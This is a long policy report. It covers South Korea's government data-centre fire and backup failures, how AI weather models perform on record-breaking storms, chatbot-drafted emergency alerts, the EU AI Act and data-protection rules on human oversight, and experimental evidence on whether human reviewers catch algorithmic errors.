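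The state auditor published its findings in September 2026. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), contractors had illegally subcontracted the work to two firms that were not registered to do electrical work. Workers dismantled the battery racks without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cables. When the fire started, the centre's staff asked firefighters not to use water. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that an official had earlier turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone.

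The fire broke out at about 20:15 and gutted one server room on the fifth floor. Between 02:50 and 06:20 the next morning, staff shut down every system in the centre. The government first counted 647 stopped systems and did not establish until 9 October that there were 709, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. The fire had destroyed only 96 of them.

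| Date | Days after the fire | Systems running again |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 3 | 47 of the 647 then counted |
| 9 October | 13 | 27% of 709 |
| 17 October | 21 | 357 (50%) |
| 14 November | 49 | 693 (98%) |
| 30 December | 95 | 709 (100%) |

Officials first expected to restore the 96 destroyed systems in two to three weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *As of the morning of the 29th, 47 out of 647 systems*. But even undamaged machines could not restart until engineers repaired the cooling on the lower floors and cleaned dust out of equipment on the fifth floor. On 17 October, 357 systems were working, but about 250 or more of those that had not burned were still down. The last 16 systems came back only after staff moved them to a centre in Daegu.

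### How offices worked without their computers

The government texted the whole country at 8 a.m. on 27 September. It also asked agencies to extend tax and document deadlines until the systems returned, according to The Korea Daily's *Operations remain halted for 647 government systems after data center fire*. An official with the authority to grant an extension can do so without a computer. In 2020, by contrast, California's unemployment office disqualified claims because it had not processed people's replies in time.

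Banks could not check customers' resident registration cards against government records, so they asked for other identification, such as a driving licence. Customers might also have to hand in documents that the banks' computers normally fetched from the state, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government*. By the following Monday the banks were still in emergency mode, but The Korea Times' *Gov't data disruptions hit Korea's financial services ahead of Chuseok holiday* (2025) found no reports of major breakdowns for customers.

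Post offices had a harder time. They had to suspend all their financial services, including withdrawals, transfers and insurance payments, while expecting 1.6 million items of mail daily before the Chuseok holiday, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Internet Post Office Out of Service*. Korea Post told foreign postal operators that it could not verify the status of items, according to the carrier Asendia's *Rep. of Korea* (2025). A bank can accept a different identity card, but a post office would have needed a separate copy of the accounts to check a customer's balance and pay out cash safely.

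The fire also disrupted the system that locates mobile phones calling 119, the fire and ambulance number. Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, then began working with the police on sharing systems, The Asia Business Daily reported. It would have been safer to agree this beforehand, because some callers are lost or unable to speak and can't tell the operator where they are.

The disease control agency had one of the better fallbacks, although it had to build part of it during the outage. Its system for collecting reports of infectious diseases was down until 28 October. The agency immediately told health workers to report the most dangerous diseases through its telephone hotline. For diseases that doctors must report within 24 hours, it built forms on a commercial website within a day. Doctors phoned or faxed local health centres, whose staff filled in the forms.

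For the main diseases it compared, the agency counted 3,913 cases through the forms. After it restored the official system and health centres entered the missing reports, the total for the same period was 4,098, about 5% higher. Most of the difference was in chickenpox and hepatitis C, probably because laboratories confirmed some cases later. The agency was assessing its own work, and nobody measured whether reports arrived more slowly than usual. Even so, it kept national reporting going for a month with phones and simple forms. It already had a hotline and a ranking of diseases by urgency, and its staff knew which details they could leave out. They did not collect names or birth dates, so they could use a commercial website without putting patients' identities on it.

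### Why backups did not bring the services back

To restart a service, staff need a backup copy of its data and working servers with the right software. A disaster recovery system provides those servers at a second site. Only 54 of the 709 systems had one, and staff used just seven of those recovery systems in the recovery, according to 김 (2026), in *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공*. Another 237 kept their backups in the same server room as the originals. None of the 96 destroyed systems had recovery servers, according to figures from a lawmaker's office in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*.

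The fire also destroyed G-Drive, the civil servants' shared drive. According to the technology site Red Hot Cyber, about 750,000 officials used it and it held 858 terabytes. The site also says that the backups burned in the same building, but the auditors found that the service had never backed up the drive, because its files were large and had no standard format. Size was not a good reason, since eleven Snowballs could have held everything on the drive, and even a copy several months old would have been much better than none. Officials had to recover what they could from their own computers, correspondence and paper files.

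Unclear responsibility made the gaps harder to close. The service ran the buildings and machines, the ministries ran the software, and nobody managed the risk to both. One agency that used the centre told the AI strategy committee that in March 2024 it had asked for a recovery system for software in the most important grade. The service replied that nobody could build one until it had settled its policy for that grade.

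The service had about 300 civil servants and relied on roughly 1,000 contract workers. A former official said its pay made it hard to recruit good staff. Better equipment would not have fixed every weakness. During an earlier network failure in 2023, a warning went unnoticed for nearly seven hours because the alert window was switched off, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Went on Vacation Despite Knowing of Network Outage*.

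The service's fire manual also gave no target times for restoring different systems. Staff concentrated on the worst-damaged server rooms instead of the most urgent services, and 12 of the 58 systems with the highest recovery priority took more than three weeks to return, according to Financial News. Priorities still had some effect, since 77.5% of first-grade systems were running by 17 October, compared with about 40% of fourth-grade ones, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. But the grades were unreliable because they depended partly on the number of users, so some systems that mattered a great deal to a few people had a low grade.

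### Deciding which systems get a second site

The committee proposed new grades, each with a target time for recovery.

| Grade | Example | Time to restore | Recovery arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Resident register | Up to 1 hour | Two sites run at the same time |
| A2 | Welfare portal | 3–12 hours | A second site stands by |
| A3 | Officials' document system | 1–5 days | Staff restore copied data on other servers |
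| A4 | An agency's home page | No target | A backup stored elsewhere |

In August 2026 South Korea's interior ministry finished grading 15,033 public information systems by their effect on people's lives. It put 73 in A1, including the police emergency number and earthquake warnings, and 94% in A4, according to 한 (2026) in *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편*.

Cost explains why so few systems are in the top grade. The government's plans for 2026 set aside 212 billion won for 13 systems that run at two sites at once, or about 16 billion won each. Copying the data of another 121 systems would cost 94 billion won, less than 1 billion each. The total of 306 billion won is more than the 249 billion won of damage that a recovery system might have prevented, mainly lost files and wasted time. The auditors put the fire's full damage at 351 billion won, but that includes the building, which a recovery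 system would not have saved. Running every system at two sites would therefore be hard to justify, though cheap backups stored somewhere else could still be worthwhile.

The ministry wants recovery arrangements for 97 major systems by 2028 and plans to close the Daejeon centre in 2030, according to 한 (2026), in *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*. 김 (2026), in *[단독] '국정자원 화재 잊었나'...경찰 25개 정보시스템 중 20개 재해복구 미구축*, reports that 20 of the police's 25 important systems still had no disaster recovery system in October 2026, often for lack of money. These include the one that sends public text alerts about missing people. The traffic police system could take several days to recover from a fire, and its second site is not due until December 2030.

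### What else a copy needs

Ukraine moved its data abroad quickly because parliament had just changed the law, officials knew what they wanted to save, and Amazon supplied equipment and engineers. In South Korea, much of the data survived, but staff had too few machines to run it on. A service official told the committee that restoring backups by hand and obtaining new equipment took up much of the recovery time. The daily copy of Diia's software matters because Ukraine could have faced the same delay abroad if it had saved only its data.

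The best place for a second site depends on the disaster. South Korea's interior ministry told the committee that recovery time approaches zero if the two centres are no more than 50 kilometres apart. At that distance, the second centre would survive a battery fire at the first, but an earthquake or an invasion could disable both. A copy abroad is safer from those dangers, but it may take longer to activate and needs a host government and company willing to keep it running.

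The committee wants to keep confidential data in state-controlled centres, with a specially protected site at Gongju, near Daejeon, as the last store of backups. This would protect secrets better than Ukraine's approach, but the most sensitive records would remain inside the country during a war.

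## AI forecasts and record-breaking storms, 2025 and 2026

The failure of an AI weather model is harder to notice than the shutdown of South Korean government computers after the Daejeon fire. When a storm is stronger than any in the model's records, the model still produces forecasts, and the bad ones look no different from the good ones. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasts in 2025, and the best of them predicted the paths of Atlantic hurricanes up to four days ahead more accurately than the center's own forecasters. Researchers still disagree about how well such models predict record-breaking weather.

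### How an AI weather model works

A physics-based model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations that govern it, which takes an enormous supercomputer. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that an AI weather model also starts from the current state but uses relationships learned from past weather instead of solving the equations. Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, which reconstructs several decades of global weather based on observations.

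FourCastNet, an early AI model from the chip company Nvidia, moves the atmosphere forward six hours at a time:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, described by 20 variables such as wind and pressure across a global grid. M is the neural network, and θ stands for the internal numbers that training adjusts. The program uses each result as the next starting point, so 20 steps make a five-day forecast.

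AI weather models do most of their computing during training. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the leading physics-based models, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They can therefore produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together show the range of possible outcomes, with little computing.

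Training adjusts an AI model to reduce its average error on past weather, nearly all of which was ordinary. This probably helps explain why AI models often score better on average, and it is also why people doubt them in extreme conditions. Agencies also cannot simply switch off their older systems, because most AI models still get their starting conditions from those systems.

### Storms removed from the training data

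Sun and colleagues tested these doubts by removing strong storms from FourCastNet's training data. They trained one version on weather from 1979 to 2015, and others on the same data without the samples in which pressure anywhere in the tropics, or in one ocean basin, fell below 988 millibars. This roughly removes hurricanes of Category 3 to 5, the top three categories on the usual scale. They trained each version five times from different random starting values, for a total of 25 models, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

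| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About as good |
| Strong storms removed throughout the tropics | Far too weak |
| Strong storms removed in the western Pacific only | Strengthening predicted there, and as good as the full version for 3 of 13 storms |
| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Strengthening predicted there, but less well than by the full version |

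Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 kilometres an hour in a single day in 2023. Researchers ran 255 forecasts of the storm with each version of an AI model. Almost all the forecasts from the version trained on the full data reached Category 5 pressure, about a day late. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first, and its pressure never fell below 980 millibars in five days. When the researchers started this version from a storm that was already very strong, it predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range it had been trained on.

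The usual quality checks would not have exposed the problem, because the version trained without strong storms predicted global weather, weaker storms and storm tracks about as well as the full version. An agency could therefore buy a model with excellent scores and find out only during a record-breaking storm that it forecasts such storms poorly.

The western Pacific and Atlantic results are more encouraging. A storm unlike any a particular coast has experienced may still resemble one that struck somewhere else. The two storms have to be physically similar, though. The training data always included very low-pressure storms from outside the tropics, but these draw their energy from a different process and did not help.

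FourCastNet was a practical choice for the experiment because it takes little computing power to train. Sun and colleagues did not test newer models, but they expect them to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way.

### Record heat and the argument over a fair test

Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2026) compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record temperatures and winds around the world. The AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, especially for heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison was unfair because it mainly used AI models that produce a single forecast.

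Developers usually train such a model to minimise squared error, which pushes its forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 34 or 40 degrees, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 37. A city that opens its cooling centres when the forecast reaches 38 would keep them closed, despite a one-in-two chance that they will be needed. An ensemble could show that chance, because about half its runs would reach 40.

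Checking forecasts only on days when a record fell also favours models that overpredict extremes. A model that predicted a record every day would do very well in such a test, because the test leaves out the days with false alarms.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles with ensembles. Using land temperatures from 2022, they tested two Google models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, against the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which is widely regarded as the leading one. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every run in the European ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. For WeatherNext 2, the range was 9% to 17%.

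Weather agencies usually correct a raw ensemble statistically before using it. After a standard correction, the European ensemble missed as few records as the AI models did, but it raised more false alarms, predicting about 40% more records than occurred. WeatherNext 2 predicted nearly the right number.

This is good evidence that the newer AI models can predict local heat records. It does not contradict Sun and colleagues, because a record here meant the highest temperature for one place, month and time of day since 1979. An unusually warm January night would count, even though the training data would contain many hotter nights from other places. The study also covered only one year and did not test cold or wind, so Zhang's findings on those still need to be tested in an equally fair comparison.

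Tropical cyclones are a partial test of how well AI models forecast extreme wind. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a study by French researchers and the insurer AXA, also compared ensembles. The model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's position better than the physics-based European ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025. It also located the strongest winds better, but it underestimated their strength, and the European ensemble came closer. An emergency manager relying on the AI model might evacuate the right town but prepare for a weaker storm than the one that arrives.

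Averages can also hide poor forecasts of unusual tracks. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI model, predicted typhoon tracks better overall than physics-based models but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Google's model against the forecasters

The National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, and checks them all after the season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. The table shows the average error in the predicted position of Atlantic storms, converted to kilometres. The AI model is Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasting system.

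| Hours ahead | Official forecast | Google DeepMind | European physics model | US physics model (GFS) | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 58 | 49 | 70 | 85 | 170 |
| 48 | 91 | 77 | 121 | 146 | 135 |
| 72 | 151 | 123 | 190 | 238 | 103 |
| 96 | 211 | 207 | 234 | 410 | 78 |
| 120 | 312 | 321 | 323 | 671 | 59 |

The center understates DeepMind's lead at the shorter ranges by calling it slight. At three days the model's error was 18% smaller than that of forecasters who could consult the model. In the eastern Pacific its lead was largest at four days, when its error was 27% smaller. The National Weather Service's own figures for 2025 tracks don't support its claim that the official forecast surpasses any individual model over many storms.

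The sample is small, however. Successive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors, so 103 forecasts of about a dozen storms provide much less information than 103 forecasts of separate storms would.

DeepMind's model and the forecasters predicted the strength of Atlantic storms about equally well. Two days ahead, the average error in maximum wind speed was 23 kilometres an hour for the model and 24 for the forecasters. The model had extra training, which may explain the difference from Chalumeau's finding of weak winds. According to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), Google trained it on 45 years of tropical cyclone records as well as on global weather. Those records give the measured strength of storms, which the reanalysis understates. Better training data may therefore partly correct the weak winds, at least for storms that resemble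 earlier ones.

For storms from 2023 to 2025, human forecasters did better than the available models at predicting rapid intensification, a rise in maximum winds of at least 56 kilometres an hour within a day. DeepMind's model became available only in June 2025, so the comparison mostly shows that people beat the older models.

The AI model seems to have stayed ahead in 2026. By early September, with almost three months of the season left, it had predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. Google was by then also showing forecasts from a newer experimental version, so one season's results may not apply to the model forecasters use in the next.

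### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa, the storm that triggered Jamaica's catastrophe bond, was hard to forecast. It drifted slowly across very warm water for almost a week, and the models differed on when it would turn north. It struck Jamaica with winds of nearly 300 kilometres an hour, tying the Atlantic record for wind speed at landfall.

Five days earlier, when Melissa was a tropical storm with winds of about 75 kilometres an hour, the center had predicted a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica. Four days before landfall, its predicted track was off by only 20 kilometres. Jamaica had almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, according to Reinhart in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. Reinhart is a senior forecaster at the center, so he is assessing his own employer's work, but such claims are easy to check against its published forecasts.

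DeepMind's model matched or slightly beat the official track forecast. The official forecasts of storm strength up to four days ahead had smaller errors than those from any of the models.

Magnusson and Prates report in *Hurricane Melissa* that the European Centre's AI ensemble did not predict the storm's intensification at all. Some runs of the Centre's physics-based ensemble did, although none predicted a pressure as low as aircraft measured. Both ensembles also forecast the storm's northward turn too early. An official who had heard only that AI was good at forecasting hurricanes could easily have relied on the AI ensemble to predict the storm's strength.

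### How forecasters use the models

At 11 a.m. on 27 October 2025, the day before Hurricane Melissa made landfall, the National Hurricane Center's forecaster based the predicted track on a blend of DeepMind's average, a weighted combination of other models and several simpler averages. The forecaster also had pressure measurements that two aircraft had just taken in the eye, and satellite images showing the eye's size (National Hurricane Center, *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25*, 2025).

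Blending works because different types of model make different mistakes. If two models are equally accurate and neither leans consistently one way, the typical error of their average is

s × √((1 + r) / 2)

where s is the typical error of each model and r is the correlation between their errors. Two similar physics-based models might have a correlation of 0.8, in which case averaging reduces the error by only 5%. If an AI model and a physics-based one had a correlation of 0.2, averaging would reduce it by 23%. The National Weather Service makes the same point without the formula, and values the two approaches as complementary.

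Combining two models helps less if one is much better than the other. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's model alone beat all three of the main combinations up to four days ahead. In hindsight, forecasters should have given it more weight, but relying on a new model would have been risky without a full season of results.

Forecasters had reason to depart from DeepMind's model during Hurricane Melissa. Early in the storm's life, the average of the model's runs showed it turning abruptly north-east, and many of the runs showed it hitting Hispaniola, the island shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic. The American GFS model gave a similar forecast. Most other models, including the European one, showed Melissa moving slowly north-north-west, and the forecasters gave those more weight. Melissa went on to hit Jamaica. One correct decision does not prove that forecasters generally know when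 to depart from the model, and the season's track errors suggest that they often did so when they should not have.

Forecasters can also keep a forecast steady. From 2023 to 2025, official Atlantic track forecasts changed less from one update to the next than those of the main physics-based models. A steadier forecast may be more useful even if it is slightly less accurate, because a mayor organising buses can't easily reverse an evacuation every six hours.

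### Chatbots and emergency alerts

Local emergency offices use a different type of AI, the language models behind chatbots. When Hurricane Isaias threatened the Gulf Coast in 2026, an emergency manager in Alabama wanted people in his county to take the risk seriously, so he asked a chatbot for a graphic. The graphic showed where a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind, might strike the coast. He published it, but it was wrong. Grist, an environmental news outlet, heard the story from Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, who had heard it from a meteorologist.

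The case for using AI in alerts is that people often write bad ones. After a wildfire near Montecito, California, in 2017, heavy rain threatened to cause mudslides. The county told residents of a "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to leave, when most of them should have left at once. The mudslide killed 23 people. Many local officials have sent few or no alerts before, and they may be answering phones and radios while they write one.

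Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the University at Albany, gave a language model a real flood alert from New Mexico to rewrite as a demonstration for Grist. The original misspelled a word and did not identify the sender, the flooded area or the people who had to leave. The model's version was much clearer and warned people not to walk or drive through the water. But it left blanks for the location of the flood and the area to evacuate, which someone with that information still had to fill in.

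A company called EM1 trained the model on Sutton's research. EM1's executives say their own tests show that it already writes better alerts than almost any emergency manager. Around a hundred government agencies and school districts have contracts with the company. They use its technology for plans and internal preparation, but none uses it to automate extreme weather alerts.

Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, has drafted practice alerts with AI. He would let a chatbot write a real alert but wants to decide himself whether to send it. This division seems sensible as long as the person approving the alert knows enough to spot a mistake. In Alabama, the chatbot supplied the meteorology as well as the presentation, and the manager could not judge the meteorology.

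Prepared templates, which Sutton also provides, would solve much of the same problem with less risk. Wording agreed in advance could likewise have saved time in Valencia. AI is more useful for events that no template covers, but officials are also least likely to notice errors in advice about unfamiliar hazards. Faster drafting could also lead offices to send so many alerts that people start ignoring them.

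Most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but experts told Grist that many use it anyway, sometimes through personal accounts. A ban that staff ignore may be worse than limited permission, because nobody records which alerts a chatbot drafted or checks whether they were right.

### Fewer people to question a better tool

The US Department of Energy has used AI from the company Dataminr since January 2025 to report incidents around its nuclear security sites and other locations. In its official inventory, the department says the AI is used "in place of a large team". FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* notes that the entry lists no measures to reduce the risks and that the department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

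In the inventory, the phrase refers to a team that would have been needed to develop such a system, not to emergency staff the department dismissed. Stephen Weymouth of Georgetown University reads the entry as describing a substitute for building and staffing a system in-house. The department may therefore have lost no staff, but it has fewer people who understand how the system works than if it had built its own.

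A weather agency could reach the same position by cutting staff after its models improve. Average scores might seem to justify the cuts. Suppose a model is off by 100 kilometres in 95 of 100 forecasts and by 500 kilometres in the other five. A forecaster who adjusts every forecast increases the error in the 95 to 110 kilometres but reduces the five large errors to 350 kilometres. The average error is 120 kilometres for the model alone and 122 with the forecaster. The forecaster makes the average slightly worse, but improves the five forecasts most likely to leave a town unprepared.

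Several findings support this concern. Nothing in the output of the FourCastNet version trained without strong storms showed that its forecasts were failing, so someone would have had to compare them with other evidence. Forecasters predicted rapid intensification better than the older models did, and they leaned in the right direction when DeepMind's model forecast that Melissa would move towards Hispaniola. In Alabama, a meteorologist raised the problem with the graphic. If agencies cut such people, they also lose the practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed to take over from automated systems.

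However, the official track forecasts were less accurate than DeepMind's over most of the forecast range, so human adjustment reduced accuracy in ordinary cases. The hurricane center's skill was also near its record high in 2025, the year it began using AI, so there is no sign of a decline so far. Its head of science operations, Wallace Hogsett, says AI will not replace human forecasters, though most managers in his position would probably say the same.

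Showing that staff cuts weaken an agency's ability to question its models would require comparing how often forecasters caught serious errors before and after the cuts. Neither the center's verification report nor the Energy Department's inventory makes this comparison. The report does show that official track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in force, and the center thinks this is because of extra data, including measurements from aircraft. Cuts could therefore also do harm if they reduced those flights, because both the AI and physics-based models would lose good starting conditions and forecasters would have less evidence to check them against.

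## Whether human oversight works: the law and the evidence

Hurricane forecasters' jobs allow them to depart from an AI model. For some other government systems, the law requires that a person be able to overrule the computer. This protects the public only if the person notices when the computer is wrong. Experiments give mixed evidence that people do notice, and few of the experiments resemble a crisis.

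### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

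The classification depends on what a system is for. The table sets out the main crisis uses, partly following SAPEA, the European academies' review.

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Sorting emergency calls, dispatching ambulances or fire engines, triage of emergency patients | High-risk |
| Deciding who receives or loses public benefits | High-risk |
| Safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | High-risk |
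| General disaster warnings and risk forecasts | Not listed, unless they directly affect dispatch or benefits |
| A general-purpose chatbot used for drafting | Not high-risk in itself, but its developer has separate duties |
| Military or national security use | Exempt |

Even specialists find the boundaries hard to apply. SAPEA says that the high-risk list leaves out general early warning tools, yet in an example about the 2021 German floods it treats a company's early warning and damage analysis as high-risk. The act's definition of AI also excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so it probably would not cover Jamaica's table of air pressures or the Dutch barrier's closing level.

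Article 46 makes an exception for emergencies. A high-risk system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the act's requirements, before anyone uses it. A national authority can allow its use for a limited time while the check is under way, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. If there is an imminent threat to life, a civil protection agency can start using the system without permission, provided it applies for permission without undue delay. If the authority refuses, the agency must stop at once and discard the results. The duty of oversight still applies throughout. In practice, though, staff may first use a system during a disaster, when they are least able to learn its faults.

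None of this has been tested in practice. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

### Does Article 14 ban machines that act alone?

Article 14 requires oversight of high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which implies that some of these systems will act with a degree of autonomy. SAPEA states that the article explicitly prohibits systems with humans out of the loop for high-risk uses, and that this rules out fully autonomous decisions even when time is short, but the article does not use the term "loop".

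The EU AI Act requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must verify the match separately, with exceptions for policing and border control. The drafters could have used the same wording for all high-risk decisions if they had wanted a person to approve each one.

SAPEA is right about a system that nobody monitors, because it has no effective oversight. An off switch that the overseer can't reach is unlikely to be enough either. But a dispatch program that automatically sends the nearest ambulance appears to comply if a trained controller is watching and can redirect it.

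The distinction matters for systems that must act within seconds, such as the earthquake alerts in Türkiye. An agency that read Article 14 as a duty to approve each action might make such a system wait for an official, who could not read the alert in time. These alerts are probably not on the high-risk list, but a cautious legal department might apply the same reading to them anyway.

### Data protection law and Canada's contingency plans

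Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is needed for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

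A token human signature may not satisfy the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score calculated by a German agency is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a loan. An official who always accepts a fraud score could be in a similar position to the lender.

Article 22 would help someone whose benefits a program had stopped, but the right to a human review does little good if there is hardly anyone to carry it out, as in California in 2020. The article does not help with decisions about places, such as closing airspace or evacuating a valley, because no program processes an individual's data to make them.

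Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires preparation for outages more directly than these European rules do. Federal departments rate each system's impact on a four-level scale. At the lower two levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, a person must make the final decision, and the department must have a contingency plan or a backup in case the system is unavailable. That requirement would have applied to an outage like the one in Daejeon, but it would not have helped Malawi, where the drought program was available throughout and produced the wrong result.

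### What experiments have found

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies from around the world that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he concludes that the evidence does not support them. People are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and they often override it when it is right. The policies can therefore make a faulty system look acceptable, and they give agencies and vendors an official to blame when it fails. Green would require an agency to show that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

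*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments with Dutch citizens and civil servants that complicate the usual account of automation bias. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. They were given a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. In the first two studies, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

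In the second study, people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whoever the advice came from. An overseer who did this would correct some errors but let through those that confirm a prejudice. The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, found neither this pattern nor automation bias. It took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped to accuse innocent parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, good oversight may depend on a recent scandal, and the effect could fade.

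These experiments show that people treat bad advice from an algorithm much like bad advice from a person. Because they compare the two kinds of adviser, they do not show that people catch an algorithm's mistakes.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. This shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small, and occurred mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination outperformed both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

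A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose an officer reviewing a program's decisions corrects half of the wrong ones but also overturns 10% of the correct ones.

| Situation | Program correct alone | Errors the officer puts right | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 90% | 50% | 86% |
| Shock, with time to review | 60% | 50% | 74% |
| Shock, under time pressure | 60% | 10% | 58% |

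In ordinary times the officer makes the results worse, because the program gets nine decisions right for every one it gets wrong, and the officer overturns some of the correct ones. At the officer's rates of fixing and introducing errors, review improves results only when the program is right less than about 83% of the time. After a shock, the same officer is very useful if there is still time to find the errors. A trial in a normal year could therefore lead an agency to remove a reviewer it would badly need later, or to keep one who would be no use in a rush.

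### Unfamiliar cases and time pressure

The table assumes that an officer catches the same share of errors when the cases are strange. Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan tested a similar assumption in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making* (2021). They gave people an AI's advice on several prediction tasks, including whether a defendant would reoffend. Some cases were like those the AI had learned from and others were not. On familiar cases, people with the AI's advice did worse than the AI alone. On unfamiliar ones, the gap narrowed. This gives some support for human review after a distribution shift, but a narrower gap does not mean that review makes the decisions reliable. Interactive explanations of the AI's reasoning made people think the AI was more useful but did little for their accuracy.

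Emely Rosbach and colleagues studied time pressure in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025). They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI improved the results overall, but in 7% of cases its wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on wrong advice when they accepted it. With only 28 participants, this last finding is tentative. If it holds in an emergency office, rushed staff would make these mistakes about as often as usual, but the mistakes would be larger.

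Pathologists reading slides do a very different job from a duty officer in a flood, and general claims about "AI" in government often rest on comparisons of this kind. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed much-cited research on public administration in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*. They found that 41% of the papers drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support, and that 31% opened with the dangers of one type of system and then studied a different one. Their typology separates systems whose rules people wrote, learned models that experts can read, learned models that they can't, general-purpose models such as chatbots, and agents that carry out tasks themselves. An official can check a written rule line by line but has to check the facts behind a chatbot's paragraph, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about oversight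 of the other.

### The call screeners who noticed

The best evidence for human oversight comes from practice in the child welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. A computer tool uses public records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be removed from home. For the highest scores, the office investigates unless a supervisor agrees not to.

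After the tool went into use, a technical fault caused it to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners had changed their behaviour in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

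The screeners could do this because they had information besides the score. They had heard or read the caller's allegation, and they could look up the family's records themselves. If a family with a long and worrying history received a low score, they could see that the score did not fit, even without understanding the program or knowing about the fault.

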